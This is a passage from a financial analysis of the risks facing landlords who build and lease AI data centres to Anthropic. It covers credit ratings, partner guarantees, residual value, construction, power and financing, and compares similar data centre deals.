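Lenders usually rely on ratings from Moody's, S&P and Fitch, and none of the three had published one for Anthropic by 23 November. In September, Rao (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic eye credit ratings ahead of IPOs* that bankers had pressed for quick investment-grade ratings for both companies. Managers of large bond funds are less hopeful and expect a rating in the BB range, below investment grade, according to Radar Digital's account of the Wall Street Journal's reporting.

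KBRA, a smaller agency, gave Anthropic its BB+ rating in June, based on limited information. According to *Anthropic信用评级曝光* (许, 2026), a Chinese account of the Financial Times' reporting, KBRA's analysts saw revenue and adjusted operating profit but not free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and investment. They made their own assumptions and used a risk score instead of a full financial model. Anthropic has since published audited accounts for 2025 and raised a lot of money, so the larger agencies will have much better evidence.

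Roughly one in ten companies rated BB has defaulted within ten years, compared with about one in thirty of those rated BBB, the lowest investment-grade category. These averages come mostly from older, slow-growing businesses, so they are only a rough guide to Anthropic. Even with a BB rating, the tenant is still most likely to pay its rent in full for a decade.

Investment-grade ratings from two of the three main agencies could release Anthropic from some guarantees and restrictions in its credit line. With a better rating, it could also borrow more cheaply and rely less on partners to support its leases.

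### How Google and Broadcom lend their credit to Anthropic

A guarantee from a company with a better credit rating than the tenant lets a project borrow at an interest rate based mainly on the guarantor's ability to pay. In return, the guarantor may receive a fee, shares or the right to take over the building's capacity.

Google has used its credit in this way for several of the buildings Anthropic will occupy, and it benefits as Anthropic's supplier and shareholder. Some of its promises are conditional, so lenders still have to check which events would require Google to pay.

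The companies' own filings confirm that Broadcom, not Google, backs the $35 billion chip loan. Cape Fear Advisors traced the loan through documents from Google, Broadcom, the investment firm Apollo and the insurer Athene. A separate company borrowed the money to buy Google's chips and lease them to Anthropic, and Broadcom guaranteed $29 billion of the debt. Broadcom refers only to "a customer" in its regulatory filing but names Anthropic in its press release. Bloomberg probably named Google as the backer because Google supplies the chips and separately backs some of the buildings.

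Broadcom's guarantee does not cover about $4.4 billion of junior debt, which is repaid only after the senior debt. The junior lenders rely on Anthropic's own credit and receive about 8.5%, compared with 5.75% on the senior loans. The difference of 2.75 percentage points reflects both the junior debt's lower rank and its lack of a guarantee. Paying that much more interest on the $840 million loan in the 100 MW example would cost the owners of a Theseus building $23 million a year and reduce their annual return by more than six percentage points.

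Forkast calls Broadcom's promise a "residual value backstop", which normally covers what lenders are still owed after they have sold or re-let the equipment. A rent guarantee pays sooner, when the tenant misses a payment. Owners still paying off a data centre would much prefer a rent guarantee, because they have interest to pay every month.

Anthropic can also defer up to $42 billion of chip rent by issuing notes to Broadcom, which would leave it more cash for its landlords. But the amount owed grows at 9% a year, or 13% if Anthropic issues the notes while in breach of the agreement. At the lower rate, $42 billion left unpaid for five years would become about $66 billion. Rijo found in the S-1 exhibits that Google can make $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic depend on Anthropic's revenue. If growth slowed, Anthropic could therefore lose some of that money when it needed it.

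Theseus has announced no guarantor. Without one, its owners would rank alongside Anthropic's many other unsecured creditors if the rent stopped.

### If safety decisions slow Anthropic down

Anthropic might also grow more slowly by choice. On 30 November, Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment (making models behave as their developers intend). It had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved.

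A delay of this length should make little difference to a landlord. If Anthropic's revenue were growing by 50% a year and everything slipped by six weeks, revenue at any later date would be about 5% lower. The loss could be smaller, because Anthropic is short of computing power and could use some of the idle training capacity to serve customers.

Longer delays are possible. Anthropic warned in its November amendment that it "may imminently meet" its safety policy's threshold for AI dramatically speeding up progress, which could bring stricter precautions. Its governance also gives safety more weight than most companies' governance does. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' financial interests against its stated mission, and a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company will choose most of its directors. Those directors could hold back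 a profitable model. A government could also force Anthropic, and perhaps its rivals, to do so.

An ordinary lease would still require Anthropic to pay the rent during a pause, whatever the reason for it. If a law stopped every leading developer from training larger models, Anthropic would lose less business to rivals than if it paused alone, but all the developers would need fewer new data centres. Theseus's existing leases might then be safe, but its planned further sites might never be built.

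## What a site is worth if Anthropic leaves

If Anthropic leaves a Theseus data centre, the owners will still have a building, land and a power connection. Investors call the value of these assets at that point the residual value. It matters most if Anthropic leaves early, because the owners will have repaid little of their loan. It also matters after Anthropic has paid for the full lease, because the owners may be counting on a second tenant for much of their profit.

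### The parts of a site and how long they last

The lifetimes below are rough industry figures.

| Part | Rough useful life | Likely owner at a Theseus site |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 5 to 6 years | Anthropic, or a company that leases chips to it |
| Backup batteries | 5 to 15 years | Theseus |
| Cooling and electrical equipment | 15 to 25 years | Theseus |
| Building | 30 to 50 years | Theseus |
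| Grid connection | 30 years or more, if the supply contract continues | Theseus and the local utility |
| Land | No limit | Theseus, unless it rents the land |

If Theseus leaves the chips to others, as Anthropic's earlier deals suggest, its owners avoid the part that loses value fastest. But cooling equipment can go out of date before it wears out, because each new generation of chips may need a different system. After a 15-year lease, much of the cooling and electrical equipment would be near the end of its life anyway. The owners would have to replace it or accept a lower rent.

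Land and power last longest, but they make up only a small part of the cost. At the average shares for a new site, 7% for land and 21% for power infrastructure, they would be $336 million of the $1.2 billion building in the earlier 100 MW example. A buyer who wanted only the land and power would have to pay two and a half times that to cover the $840 million loan. Scarcity has pushed up the price of land with power, though probably not by that much. To protect their equity, the owners need a new tenant who wants the building too.

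### Why another tenant might take it quickly

In mid-2026 an empty data centre would have been easy to fill. Only 1.4% of space in the main North American markets was vacant, and 0.2% in Northern Virginia, according to CBRE. Developers in the main markets were building less than 1,500 MW that nobody had reserved, which was about six months of demand.

A company that cannot find space has to wait years for a new building. Steele reported for JLL that most tenants signing leases in 2026 were reserving space for 2028. CBRE has found that a grid connection can take more than ten years in some markets, and expects longer construction times to limit US supply until 2030. A working site would let a new tenant skip most of that wait.

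Local opposition also makes existing sites more valuable. JLL found that 79% of Americans support US leadership in AI but only 14% support building a data centre in their own community. A site that already has its permits would face much less opposition than a new one.

Rising rents would help the owners as well. JLL estimates that rents have grown by an average of 9% a year since 2020 and expects a similar pace until 2030. If market rents rose by 9% a year for five years while Anthropic's rose by 3%, the market rent would be about a third above what Anthropic was paying. The owners would then gain from its departure if they found a new tenant soon. Market rents would have to fall by a quarter from that level before a new lease brought in less than the old one.

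### Why it might stay empty

These forecasts don't cover the years when Theseus might need a new tenant. JLL expects vacancy to remain near zero through 2028, the earliest that a first Theseus building is likely to open. If Anthropic left five years later, the owners would be looking for a tenant in 2033, and nobody can predict that market from the 2026 vacancy rate.

Supply is also growing quickly. North America had more than 35 gigawatts of data centres under construction at the end of 2025, according to JLL figures that GlobeSt reported, and 66 gigawatts by mid-2026. Tenants and owner-occupiers had committed to 95% of the 66 gigawatts, leaving about 3.3 gigawatts available. If they gave back 5% of their share, the available capacity would almost double. A single empty one-gigawatt campus would increase it by nearly a third.

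Location could also be a problem. JLL says 77% of the capacity under construction is in "frontier" markets, such as West Texas and Louisiana, where land and energy are easier to get. CBRE warns that much of the demand in newer markets comes from AI-training companies with short histories. It expects demand to shift towards sites of 25 to 75 MW, closer to cities and AI users. A large rural campus built for training might therefore compete with many similar campuses for a shrinking group of tenants. Theseus has not chosen its sites, so its owners can still avoid this.

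The building limits who could move in. A rack, or cabinet, of ordinary servers needs 3 to 10 kW, and air can cool it. A rack of AI servers can need 100 kW and liquid cooling. A 100 MW building for AI might hold about 1,000 such racks, but a tenant with 10 kW racks would need space for 10,000 to use the same power. A company with ordinary servers would therefore use only a fraction of the power and would not want to pay for the rest.

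AI companies would find the building easier to use. Converting an air-cooled data centre to liquid cooling can delay its opening by more than six months, according to CBRE, but a new Theseus building would almost certainly have liquid cooling from the start. Anthropic uses chips from several suppliers, and if it asks for a building that can take all of them, the site will be easier to let to somebody else. If Theseus instead designs the building closely around one type of chip, that design could prove expensive for the owners.

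Few companies need this much space. The largest cloud companies account for 59% of demand, specialist companies that rent out AI computing for 11% and AI developers for 7%, according to JLL. Other businesses typically want between 500 kW and 3 MW, so the owners would need more than 33 of them to fill 100 MW. The replacement would probably be a cloud company or another AI company, and either might be cutting back if a general slump had caused Anthropic to leave.

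### The 100 MW building with a new tenant

Suppose Anthropic leaves and a new tenant pays 30% less. The annual rent falls from $132 million to $92.4 million. After $12 million of running costs, net operating income is $80.4 million. After interest, the owners have $25.8 million, a return of about 7% on their original $360 million of equity.

At a capitalisation rate of 8%, the building is worth about $1.0 billion. If the owners sell it and repay the $840 million loan, they keep roughly $165 million and lose more than half their equity. The next table gives results for other falls in rent, at capitalisation rates of 8% and 10%.

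| Fall in rent | Net operating income | Cash after interest | Left after a sale at 8% | Left after a sale at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $120.0 million | $65.4 million | $660 million | $360 million |
| 15% | $100.2 million | $45.6 million | $413 million | $162 million |
| 30% | $80.4 million | $25.8 million | $165 million | Nothing; lenders lose $36 million |
| 45% | $60.6 million | $6.0 million | Nothing; lenders lose $83 million | Nothing; lenders lose $234 million |

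The building still covers its interest in every row, so patient owners could keep it and hope that rents recover. But with rent down by 30%, owners who had to sell or refinance would lose all their equity at any capitalisation rate above about 9.6%. Buyers might well demand a higher rate for a building that had just lost its first tenant.

Finding a new tenant would also take time. A year without one would cost the owners about $67 million, made up of $54.6 million in interest and $12 million in running costs. Earning that back would take more than two and a half years of income from the new lease. The cost would probably be higher, because the owners would also take over any taxes, insurance and minimum electricity charges that Anthropic had been paying. For example, paying for 60% of the site's power at an assumed 6 cents per kilowatt-hour would add about $32 million a year.

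CBRE gives no price for refitting a building, but in the example the owners would have about $98 million of the $165 million left for a refit after one empty year. A refit costing $1 million per megawatt, only a twelfth of what the building cost, would use up all of it. Another six months without rent would cost them $33 million more.

Repaying the loan gradually would protect the owners better than almost anything else. If they repaid it in equal instalments over 15 years, they would owe about $640 million after five. A sale at $1.0 billion would then leave them about $365 million, slightly more than their original equity. If Anthropic stayed for the full 15 years, the owners would have no debt left, and selling the land and power infrastructure at cost would return most of their original investment.

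### How Meta guarantees the value of its Louisiana campus

Meta has dealt with this problem by contract at Hyperion, a data centre campus in rural Louisiana. In October 2025, Meta (2025) announced that funds managed by Blue Owl would own 80% of the venture developing the campus, and Meta 20%. The venture plans to spend about $27 billion on the buildings and their "long-lived power, cooling, and connectivity infrastructure", a description that leaves out the chips. S&P Global Ratings' *Understanding Our 'A+' Rating For Meta & Blue Owl Data Center Megaproject* puts the campus at 2.064 gigawatts, so it costs about $13 million per megawatt, close to the figure in the 100 MW example.

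Meta will rent the whole campus on initial leases of only four years, which it can renew for up to 20 years in total. Leases to large technology companies are usually for at least ten years, according to Bisnow. IFR's *Moody's opinion threatens to derail off-balance-sheet data centre deals* (2026) attributes the shorter terms to fears that chips will go out of date quickly and doubts about whether AI will be profitable. Meta's rent for the initial leases is about $12.3 billion, less than half of what the campus costs, so the owners could not recover their money from those leases alone.

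Meta therefore added a residual value guarantee covering the first 16 years of operations. If Meta ends a lease or decides not to renew it, and certain other conditions are met, it pays the venture any amount by which the property's value at that time falls below an agreed sum. The agreed sums total about $28 billion and decline over time.

Suppose the total had fallen to $20 billion when Meta left. Meta would pay the venture $5 billion if the campus was worth $15 billion, and nothing if it was worth $22 billion. In both cases the venture would keep the campus and could rent it to someone else, but the owners would have to find that tenant. After 16 years they would also bear the whole risk of a fall in value.

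The guarantee seems designed mainly to protect lenders, since $28 billion is close to the project's $27.3 billion of debt. Bloomberg's *Meta’s Backstop Is Linchpin for $26 Billion AI Data-Center Deal* (2025) reported that the guarantee made "all the difference" in getting lenders to compete for the loan.

Rating agencies disagree about how to treat such guarantees. S&P does not count the guarantee as part of Meta's debt, because an outside appraiser valued the campus well above the guaranteed amount. According to IFR, Moody's believes the accounting does not match the deal's likely economics and may adjust its own figure for Meta's debt. It is encouraging for landlords that an appraiser expected a rural campus to hold its value. But the estimate dates from 2025, when the market was strong, and the lenders evidently wanted more protection than an appraisal.

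Meta has since used the same ownership split again. In July it formed a $14 billion venture with BlackRock for a one-gigawatt data centre in El Paso (Stanciuc, 2026, *Meta and BlackRock form a $14bn venture*). BlackRock's funds own 80%, and Meta will lease the site back.

### What a similar clause would change for Theseus

The benefit of a residual value guarantee to Theseus's owners would depend on how much it covers. The table shows how two possible guarantees would work for the 100 MW building if the owners sold it when Anthropic left and still owed the full loan.

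| Value of the building | Owners keep with no guarantee | With $840 million guaranteed | With $1,200 million guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,005 million | $165 million | $165 million | $360 million |
| $600 million | Nothing; lenders lose $240 million | Nothing; lenders lose nothing | $360 million |

A guarantee equal to the loan would protect the lenders but would not directly protect the equity of Macquarie's clients and GIC, though they might benefit from a lower interest rate. To protect their equity, the guarantee would have to cover the full cost of the building.

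The guarantor matters just as much. Meta has a large advertising business and could leave Hyperion and still be able to pay. Anthropic could make the same promise, which would be useful if it left for a better site, but if it left because it had run out of money, the owners would have only another unsecured claim against it.

Google would be a much better guarantor. If its guarantee came with rights to the capacity, as its support in Kentucky can, Google could also replace Anthropic as the tenant.

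Theseus should be wary of accepting a short lease in exchange for a guarantee. In four years, the owners in the example would collect about $262 million after interest, well short of the $360 million they had put in. A four-year lease with Google's guarantee might still be safer than a 15-year lease without a guarantee. If only Anthropic guaranteed the four-year lease, the 15-year lease would almost certainly be better.

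### Whether cheaper AI shrinks the demand for sites

A new tenant may need less space if AI becomes more efficient. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, an analysis for Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching fixed scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games, and estimated that it falls about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, for example, a model could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another model matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

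If customers wanted only a fixed amount of AI work, falls like these would soon empty most data centres. But prices also fall because chips get cheaper and competition cuts profit margins, so a fall in price doesn't mean an equal fall in computing. The decline also slows, from about 75-fold a year when a model first reaches a score to less than fivefold two years later. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites other estimates of the annual fall, ranging from about threefold to a thousandfold depending on the test and the level of performance.

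So far, customers have responded to cheaper AI by using much more of it, and developers have built models that need more computing. Anthropic's spending on computing is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. If the cost of a given amount of work fell 13-fold in a year while Anthropic's spending quadrupled, it could do 52 times as much work of the same difficulty. In practice, much of the extra money goes on harder tasks and on training new models.

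A landlord needs demand for power to grow, which is different from growth in spending. Suppose better chips and software doubled the AI work each megawatt could do every year. If demand for that work tripled each year, customers would need 50% more megawatts, but if it grew by only 50%, they would need a quarter fewer. Hardware is becoming more productive. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

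The best evidence that demand has kept ahead comes from JLL, because it measures power. Companies took up 25 gigawatts of North American data centre capacity in the first half of 2026, twice as much as a year earlier, even though AI had become far cheaper. Some were reserving space for work they expected later, so the figure partly reflects their forecasts. Epoch AI pointed out that the computing now under construction could support more AI agents than the United States has workers, and asked whether there will be enough work for them.

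A cheaper rival that took Anthropic's customers might also take over its building. The owners would be in more trouble if customers ran out of new uses for AI while efficiency kept improving. There was little sign of this in 2026, but the leases would run into the 2040s, and a few years of rapid growth are a weak guide to demand that far ahead.

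## Who bears the risks of construction, power and borrowing?

Theseus's owners could lose money even if Anthropic pays its rent on time. A building might open late, electricity might cost more than planned, or a loan might have to be replaced with a more expensive one. Each project will need contracts that divide such losses among the owners, the builder, the tenant and the lenders, but the parties have not published any.

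| Risk | Who usually bears it | What the August announcement settles |
|---|---|---|
| Late or over-budget building | The builder up to a limit, then the owners | Theseus develops the sites, and Macquarie-managed funds and GIC supply most of the equity |
| Price of the site's electricity and fuel | The tenant | Nothing |
| Higher electricity bills for local consumers | The consumers, unless somebody agrees to pay | Anthropic will cover the increase |
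| Refused permits | The owners, until the lease is binding | The three parties look for sites together, but nobody has said who pays for failed ones |
| Higher interest rates | The owners | Nothing |

### Late and over-budget buildings

A developer usually hires a main contractor at a fixed or guaranteed maximum price, so the contractor pays if labour or concrete costs more than expected. The owners still pay for design changes and for equipment they buy themselves, which at a data centre often includes transformers, generators and cooling systems. A busy contractor can charge more for a fixed price or refuse to offer one.

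If the building is late, the contractor owes the owners a fixed sum for each day of delay, often up to a limit of 10% to 20% of the contract price. It normally owes nothing for delays outside its control, such as extreme weather. The owners may have to give the tenant a period of free rent, and the tenant can often cancel the lease if the building isn't ready by an agreed deadline.

If the 100 MW building from the earlier example opens six months late, interest on the full loan over that period costs about $27 million. If the lease gives Anthropic one rent-free day for each day of delay, the owners also lose $66 million of rent. A contractor paying $250,000 a day would owe them about $46 million, leaving a loss of $48 million, or 13% of their equity. If the construction contract was worth $800 million and capped these payments at 10% of that value, they would stop after 320 days, even if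 the building was still unfinished.

Cancellation would be much more damaging. Nebius, a cloud company, disclosed in 2025 that Microsoft could cancel capacity if Nebius missed its delivery dates and could not offer substitute capacity. A tenant short of computing power is unlikely to use such a right, but if market rents had fallen since it signed, a missed deadline would let it leave an expensive lease for free.

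For now, Anthropic would lose from delays too. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* distinguishes capacity that Anthropic has contracted from capacity that is "actually powered, permitted and online". It describes late projects as a problem for both Anthropic's growth and its profit margins. Anthropic has already had to rent expensive computing power at short notice.

In November 2025 CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, cut its revenue forecast for the year by about $150 million because an outside developer was late. The Wall Street Journal reported that rain and wind had kept contractors from pouring concrete at a site in Denton, Texas, for about 60 days. CoreWeave's customer agreed to a later schedule and kept the full contract, so most of the revenue was postponed rather than lost. In December Bloomberg reported that Oracle had delayed some data centres for OpenAI from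 2027 to 2028 because of shortages of labour and materials. Oracle denied any delay to sites it needed to meet its commitments.

Other projects have gone to plan. Riot completed the first 25 MW of its AMD project "on time and on budget", according to Pulse 2.0's *Riot Platforms Signs 241MW Of AI Data Center Leases*, though that was a much smaller job than a new AI campus. The lease for Riot's larger Rockdale building should run until June 2048, The Block reported, which is exactly 20 years after the second half is due to open. If the end date moves with the opening, a delay would postpone Riot's rent without shortening the lease.

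Developers rarely publish cost overruns at single sites. One project to watch is the data centre that TeraWulf, another bitcoin miner that has moved into the business, is building for Anthropic in Hawesville, Kentucky. In an energy plan for the state government, TeraWulf estimated that about 370 MW would cost $3.5 billion to $4.0 billion, which is well below CBRE's cost per megawatt for the most demanding buildings. At the $12 million per megawatt used in the example, the site would cost at least $440 million more than TeraWulf expects.

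Lenders rarely increase a loan to cover an overrun. If the 100 MW building cost 21% more than planned, the owners would have to contribute another $252 million. Their equity would grow from $360 million to $612 million, and their annual return would fall from 18% to 11%.

### Paying for electricity

The Kentucky site is the best public guide to how a power contract might work for Theseus. Anthropic leased it for 20 years in July 2026, and it should receive its first power in late 2027, according to Quartz (2026). The landlord, TeraWulf, has the contract with the local utilities:

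- The utilities buy power on the regional wholesale market and pass on the full cost.
- TeraWulf pays for all necessary upgrades to transmission lines.
- It provides security worth twice its highest expected monthly bill. If unpaid bills exceed this, the utilities can charge it daily, with payment due the next business day.
- One of the charges rises per kilowatt if the site uses less power than planned.
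- In some grid emergencies, the utilities can cut the site's power before anyone else's.

TeraWulf's tax estimates imply an electricity bill of about $230 million a year at full use, or 5.5 cents per kilowatt-hour. Landlords normally pass such bills on to the tenant, but TeraWulf owes the money to the utilities. If Anthropic paid late or disputed a bill, TeraWulf would have to pay the utilities first.

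The power contract's initial term is 15 years, five years shorter than the lease, but it can continue in five-year extensions, so the mismatch is probably manageable. A greater worry is that when TeraWulf submitted the energy plan, it had already leased the site to Anthropic and started building, but Kentucky's utility regulator had not yet approved the power contract. Theseus could avoid this risk by waiting for approval before it builds, though its data centres might then open later.

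Developers that can't wait for the grid increasingly generate their own power. Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) counted 177 gigawatts of planned gas generation dedicated to data centres. Batteries can also help a site connect sooner, because they can supply it when the grid is under strain. Macquarie's *Calibrant Energy is supporting Aligned Data Centers accelerate data centre growth* describes a battery project at Aligned, so Macquarie has some experience with them.

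Anthropic has agreed to pay for the gas at some of its planned sites. The 20-year power and data centre arrangements in its S-1 include take-or-pay payments for computing and do not cap the fuel costs passed to Anthropic, according to Global Data Center Hub.

This protects a landlord from a large risk. Going by the Kentucky site, 100 MW of computers need about 120 MW of electricity. Supplying that all year with typical gas generators would take about $36 million of gas at $4 per million British thermal units. If the price doubled and the owners had to pay the increase, they would lose more than half of their $65.4 million of annual cash.

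Even if Anthropic pays for fuel, there may not be enough of it. Anthropic warned of possible pipeline bottlenecks in its November amendment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Bears Fuel Costs for Planned Gas-Powered Data Centers* (2026). Hong's *Anthropic inks $3.4 billion deal for gas-powered data centers* (2026) quotes the company as expecting more competition "for the same natural gas supply and pipeline capacity". If a finished building had no gas, the lease would determine whether Anthropic still owed rent. Owners would want rent to start when the building is ready, while a tenant would prefer to wait until the power is on.

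Anthropic may also supply the generators. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic had taken over orders for 1.7 gigawatts of generators from OnePWR, a Texas equipment supplier, for $3.4 billion. Neither company had confirmed this by 8 November, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's SEC Filing Cites Power Limits as FT Reports $3.4 Billion Deal* (2026). The price is about $2 million per megawatt. Generators for the 100 MW building would cost around $240 million, a fifth of the cost of the building. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic skips six-year waitlist with massive $3.4 billion gas turbine generator deal* suggests that other buyers might wait six years. If Anthropic put some of these generators on Theseus sites, the owners would need less equity and could open the sites sooner. But if Anthropic left and took the generators, the owners might have a site without power.

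Global Data Center Hub reported that Anthropic has also guaranteed up to $500 million of another data centre provider's power contract. That would cover about two years of electricity at the Kentucky site. A guarantee like this mainly reassures the power supplier, but it also makes the landlord's project easier to finance.

### Anthropic's pledge on consumers' bills

A data centre can raise other people's electricity bills by requiring new power lines or by competing for a limited supply of power. In February 2026, Anthropic promised to pay for "100% of the grid upgrades" needed to connect its data centres, through higher monthly charges. It also said it would try to bring enough new power generation online to match their use, and would cover the effect of its demand on prices where it had not done so.

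Plautz (2026), in *Anthropic pledges to cover data center electricity costs*, described this as a promise to pay the full cost of the data centres' electricity. Anthropic would owe that anyway, directly or through its landlord, but the promise to pay for the effect on everyone else is new.

The pledge applies to data centres that partners develop for Anthropic, and the August announcement explicitly extends it to Theseus. Anthropic has promised only to explore further measures where it leases space in existing data centres.

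The cost of a new power line is fairly easy to find in a utility's accounts, though people can dispute how to split it when the line also serves other customers. A data centre's effect on electricity prices is much harder to measure, because nobody can observe what the price would have been without it. Analysts have to model the market with and without its demand. The independent monitor of PJM, the largest US grid operator, did this for all existing and expected data centres in PJM's region and estimated that they had added $9.3 billion to the cost of securing enough generating capacity for the year from June 2025.

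Small differences between models could cost Anthropic a lot. In a region where consumers use 50 million megawatt-hours a year, Anthropic would owe $20 million a year if the modelled price increase from a Theseus site were 40 cents per megawatt-hour, and $50 million if it were $1.

Analysts also have to decide how much of a price rise to attribute to each data centre. If a grid has enough spare power for one new data centre, but two open and together raise consumers' bills by $30 million, each could be said to have caused the whole increase, because bills would not have risen without it. Each owner could equally argue that its own data centre would have been harmless if the other had not opened. According to EconoTimes, an MIT paper estimated that data centres had raised US residential electricity rates by 2.1%, but that figure does not show how much Anthropic owes.

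Anthropic plans to work out the price effects with utilities and outside experts. It has not published a formula or named anyone to settle disagreements, and a household would probably struggle to enforce a public pledge in court. A state regulator could make the pledge binding by adding a charge to the site's electricity contract, but whoever signed the contract would then have to pay it. At Hawesville the signatory is TeraWulf, and at a Theseus site it could be Theseus.

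The owners would therefore want a lease that requires Anthropic to repay such charges immediately, even while it disputes them. The Kentucky power contract is strong enough to protect local customers from the direct cost of serving the site, but an extra 482 MW of demand could still raise wholesale prices for other utilities in the region.

### Local opposition and state rules

If a county refuses a permit before there is a binding lease, the owners usually lose what they have spent on the site. They can limit the loss by paying for an option on the land and buying it only once they have permission. A platform also helps because it spreads these costs over several sites.

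Refusals may become more common. Voters backed tighter limits in at least 46 of roughly 50 local ballot measures on data centres in 2026, according to Ballotpedia figures reported by EconoTimes. The Kentucky site has also drawn opposition, even though it replaces a closed aluminium smelter (Skibell, 2026, *Bitcoin miner bets on AI with $19B deal in Kentucky*).

States are adding rules of their own. A 2025 Texas law requires new sites using 75 MW or more to help pay for their grid connection and to let the grid operator cut them off in an emergency. Kentucky's governor issued an order on data centres in August 2026, a month after Anthropic signed its lease. TeraWulf responded with the energy plan, which covers electricity bills, local taxes and consultation with residents. The company argues that its power contract already meets the order's requirements.

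A good lease specifies who pays when the rules change after signing. Often the tenant accepts higher running costs and the owner pays for changes to the building. Theseus could also build outside the United States, which the announcement describes as its initial focus. Olivia Shen of the USSC, a research centre in Sydney, said local opposition and uncertain US regulation were reasons for Anthropic to diversify abroad. Anthropic had expressed interest in up to 5 gigawatts of capacity in New South Wales.

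### US review of foreign investors

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviews some foreign investments for risks to national security, and the president can block or reverse them. GIC would count as a state investor. Whether CFIUS could review a Theseus project depends on what Theseus buys.

CFIUS can review deals that give a foreign investor control of an existing US business. Its regulations do not treat starting a new business as such a deal, so a data centre built on empty land may fall outside this power. If Theseus bought an existing developer or a working data centre, CFIUS could review the purchase.

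A stricter rule applies to businesses involved in critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. An investor that is at least 49% owned by a foreign government generally has to notify CFIUS before acquiring 25% or more of the votes in such a business. The committee's list of critical infrastructure includes data centres at the landing point of an undersea cable, but not ordinary ones. Power plants that are part of the main grid can also count, which might matter if Theseus bought a site with its own generation.

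CFIUS has separate rules for land. It can review a foreign investor's purchase or lease of land near more than 200 military sites, within one mile of some and up to 100 miles of others. The rules cover empty land, with exceptions for many urban areas, so a large rural campus could easily be within range. Investors from Australia can be exempt from the land rules, but a Macquarie fund would qualify only if its directors and main investors met certain tests. Singapore is not on the list of exempt countries.

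The main effect of a CFIUS review on Theseus would probably be delay. The first stage takes up to 45 days, and a full investigation can add another 45. Foreign state money does not automatically rule out owning US data centres, since Abu Dhabi's MGX was among the buyers of Aligned, whose sale closed nine months after it was agreed. If CFIUS objected to a particular site, GIC might have to give up some rights or withdraw. If it withdrew, Macquarie's clients or a new investor would have to replace its equity. CFIUS keeps filings confidential, so the lack of a public record does not show whether Theseus has filed.

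### Interest rates and refinancing

Construction loans usually have a floating interest rate, which moves with the market. If the rate on the $840 million loan in the 100 MW example rose by two percentage points, the owners would pay another $16.8 million a year in interest, about a quarter of their $65.4 million of cash. Their annual return would fall from 18% to 13.5%.

Lenders often require the owners to fix the interest rate on most of their debt with a swap, a contract in which a bank pays the floating rate in exchange for fixed payments. The owners could also share the risk with Anthropic. Some leases for purpose-built property set the first year's rent only once the owner knows its borrowing costs. After that, changes in interest rates normally don't affect the rent.

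A swap does not help once the loan falls due. Construction loans typically last three to five years, while the lease may run for 15 or 20. A new lender will check how comfortably the building's income covers the payments. It might, for example, require net operating income of at least 1.3 times the annual payments on a loan repaid over 15 years.

| Interest rate | Annual payments on $840 million | Income divided by payments | Largest loan allowed |
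|---|---|---|---|
| 6.5% | $89 million | 1.34 | About $868 million |
| 8.5% | $101 million | 1.19 | About $767 million |

At 8.5%, the owners would have to find another $73 million, a fifth of their original equity, even if Anthropic had paid every bill. If they could not, they might have to pay for an extension, sell part of the project or lose it to the lender. If rising rent increased net operating income by 3% a year for three years, the largest loan allowed would be about $838 million, almost enough to repay the old one.

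Owners can avoid most of this risk with long-term bonds like those for River Bend, but they may then have to pay a penalty to refinance if interest rates fall.

Lenders also limit how much they will risk on one company. US national banks can generally lend no more than 15% of their capital to a single borrower. Theseus could borrow through a separate company for each site, but regulators can combine loans to different borrowers if the money to repay them is expected to come from the same source and the borrowers have no other income large enough to repay them. Several companies that depended on Anthropic's rent might meet that test.

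A bank with $20 billion of capital would then have a limit of $3 billion, enough for three loans of $840 million but not a fourth. Banks can share large loans, and the biggest have far more capital. But banks' own limits are often stricter than the legal ones, and loans for Anthropic's other buildings and chips may already have used some of that capacity. Theseus might therefore have to pay more to borrow or put in more equity for its later sites, even if the first ones were full and profitable. Regulators could also make borrowing harder. EconoTimes reported that in November 2026 ECB officials were considering a closer review of banks' data centre lending, including how banks estimate cash flows and value the buildings that secure their loans.

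## What comparable deals show about AI data centres as an asset class

Lenders would worry less about relying on Anthropic's rent if AI data centres were an established asset class, a group of investments similar enough to compare and trade. A bank that repossesses a flat can look up what similar flats sell for and usually find a buyer within months, whoever used to live there. If AI data centres can't be priced and resold this way, an investment in a Theseus site depends mainly on Anthropic.

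Five tests help tell the difference. The results depend on whether the tenant is an AI company, such as Anthropic, or a large cloud company, such as Microsoft or Google, which can pay the rent with income from its other businesses.

| Test | Leased to an AI company | Leased to a large cloud company |
|---|---|---|
| Can investors repeat similar contracts? | Partly; the leases are alike but the guarantees vary | Mostly |
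| Can they see prices? | Rents and bond yields, but very few sales of buildings | The same, with a few more sales |
| Does the return differ from that on their other holdings? | Only the part that comes from the site | The same, but the rent depends less on AI |
| Will buyers and lenders trade? | Lenders will, usually with a guarantee | Yes, though bond buyers have become choosier |
| Is there a record through a downturn? | No | Yes, but from before the AI boom |

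### Who owns the buildings and who rents them

Most of the deals below date from 2026. A dash marks a term that the announcements and press reports did not give.

| Site | Owner | Tenant | Size | Lease | Credit support | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rockdale, Texas | Riot Platforms | Anthropic, according to Bloomberg | 191 MW | 20 years | Not final in August | $9.1 billion of rent |
| Hawesville, Kentucky | TeraWulf | Anthropic | 401 MW | 20 years | Google, once built | $19 billion of rent |
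| Western Downs, Australia | Zerra DC | Anthropic | 2,160 MW planned | – | – | – |
| River Bend, Louisiana | Hut 8 | Fluidstack, mainly for Anthropic | 245 MW | 15 years | Google | $7.0 billion of rent |
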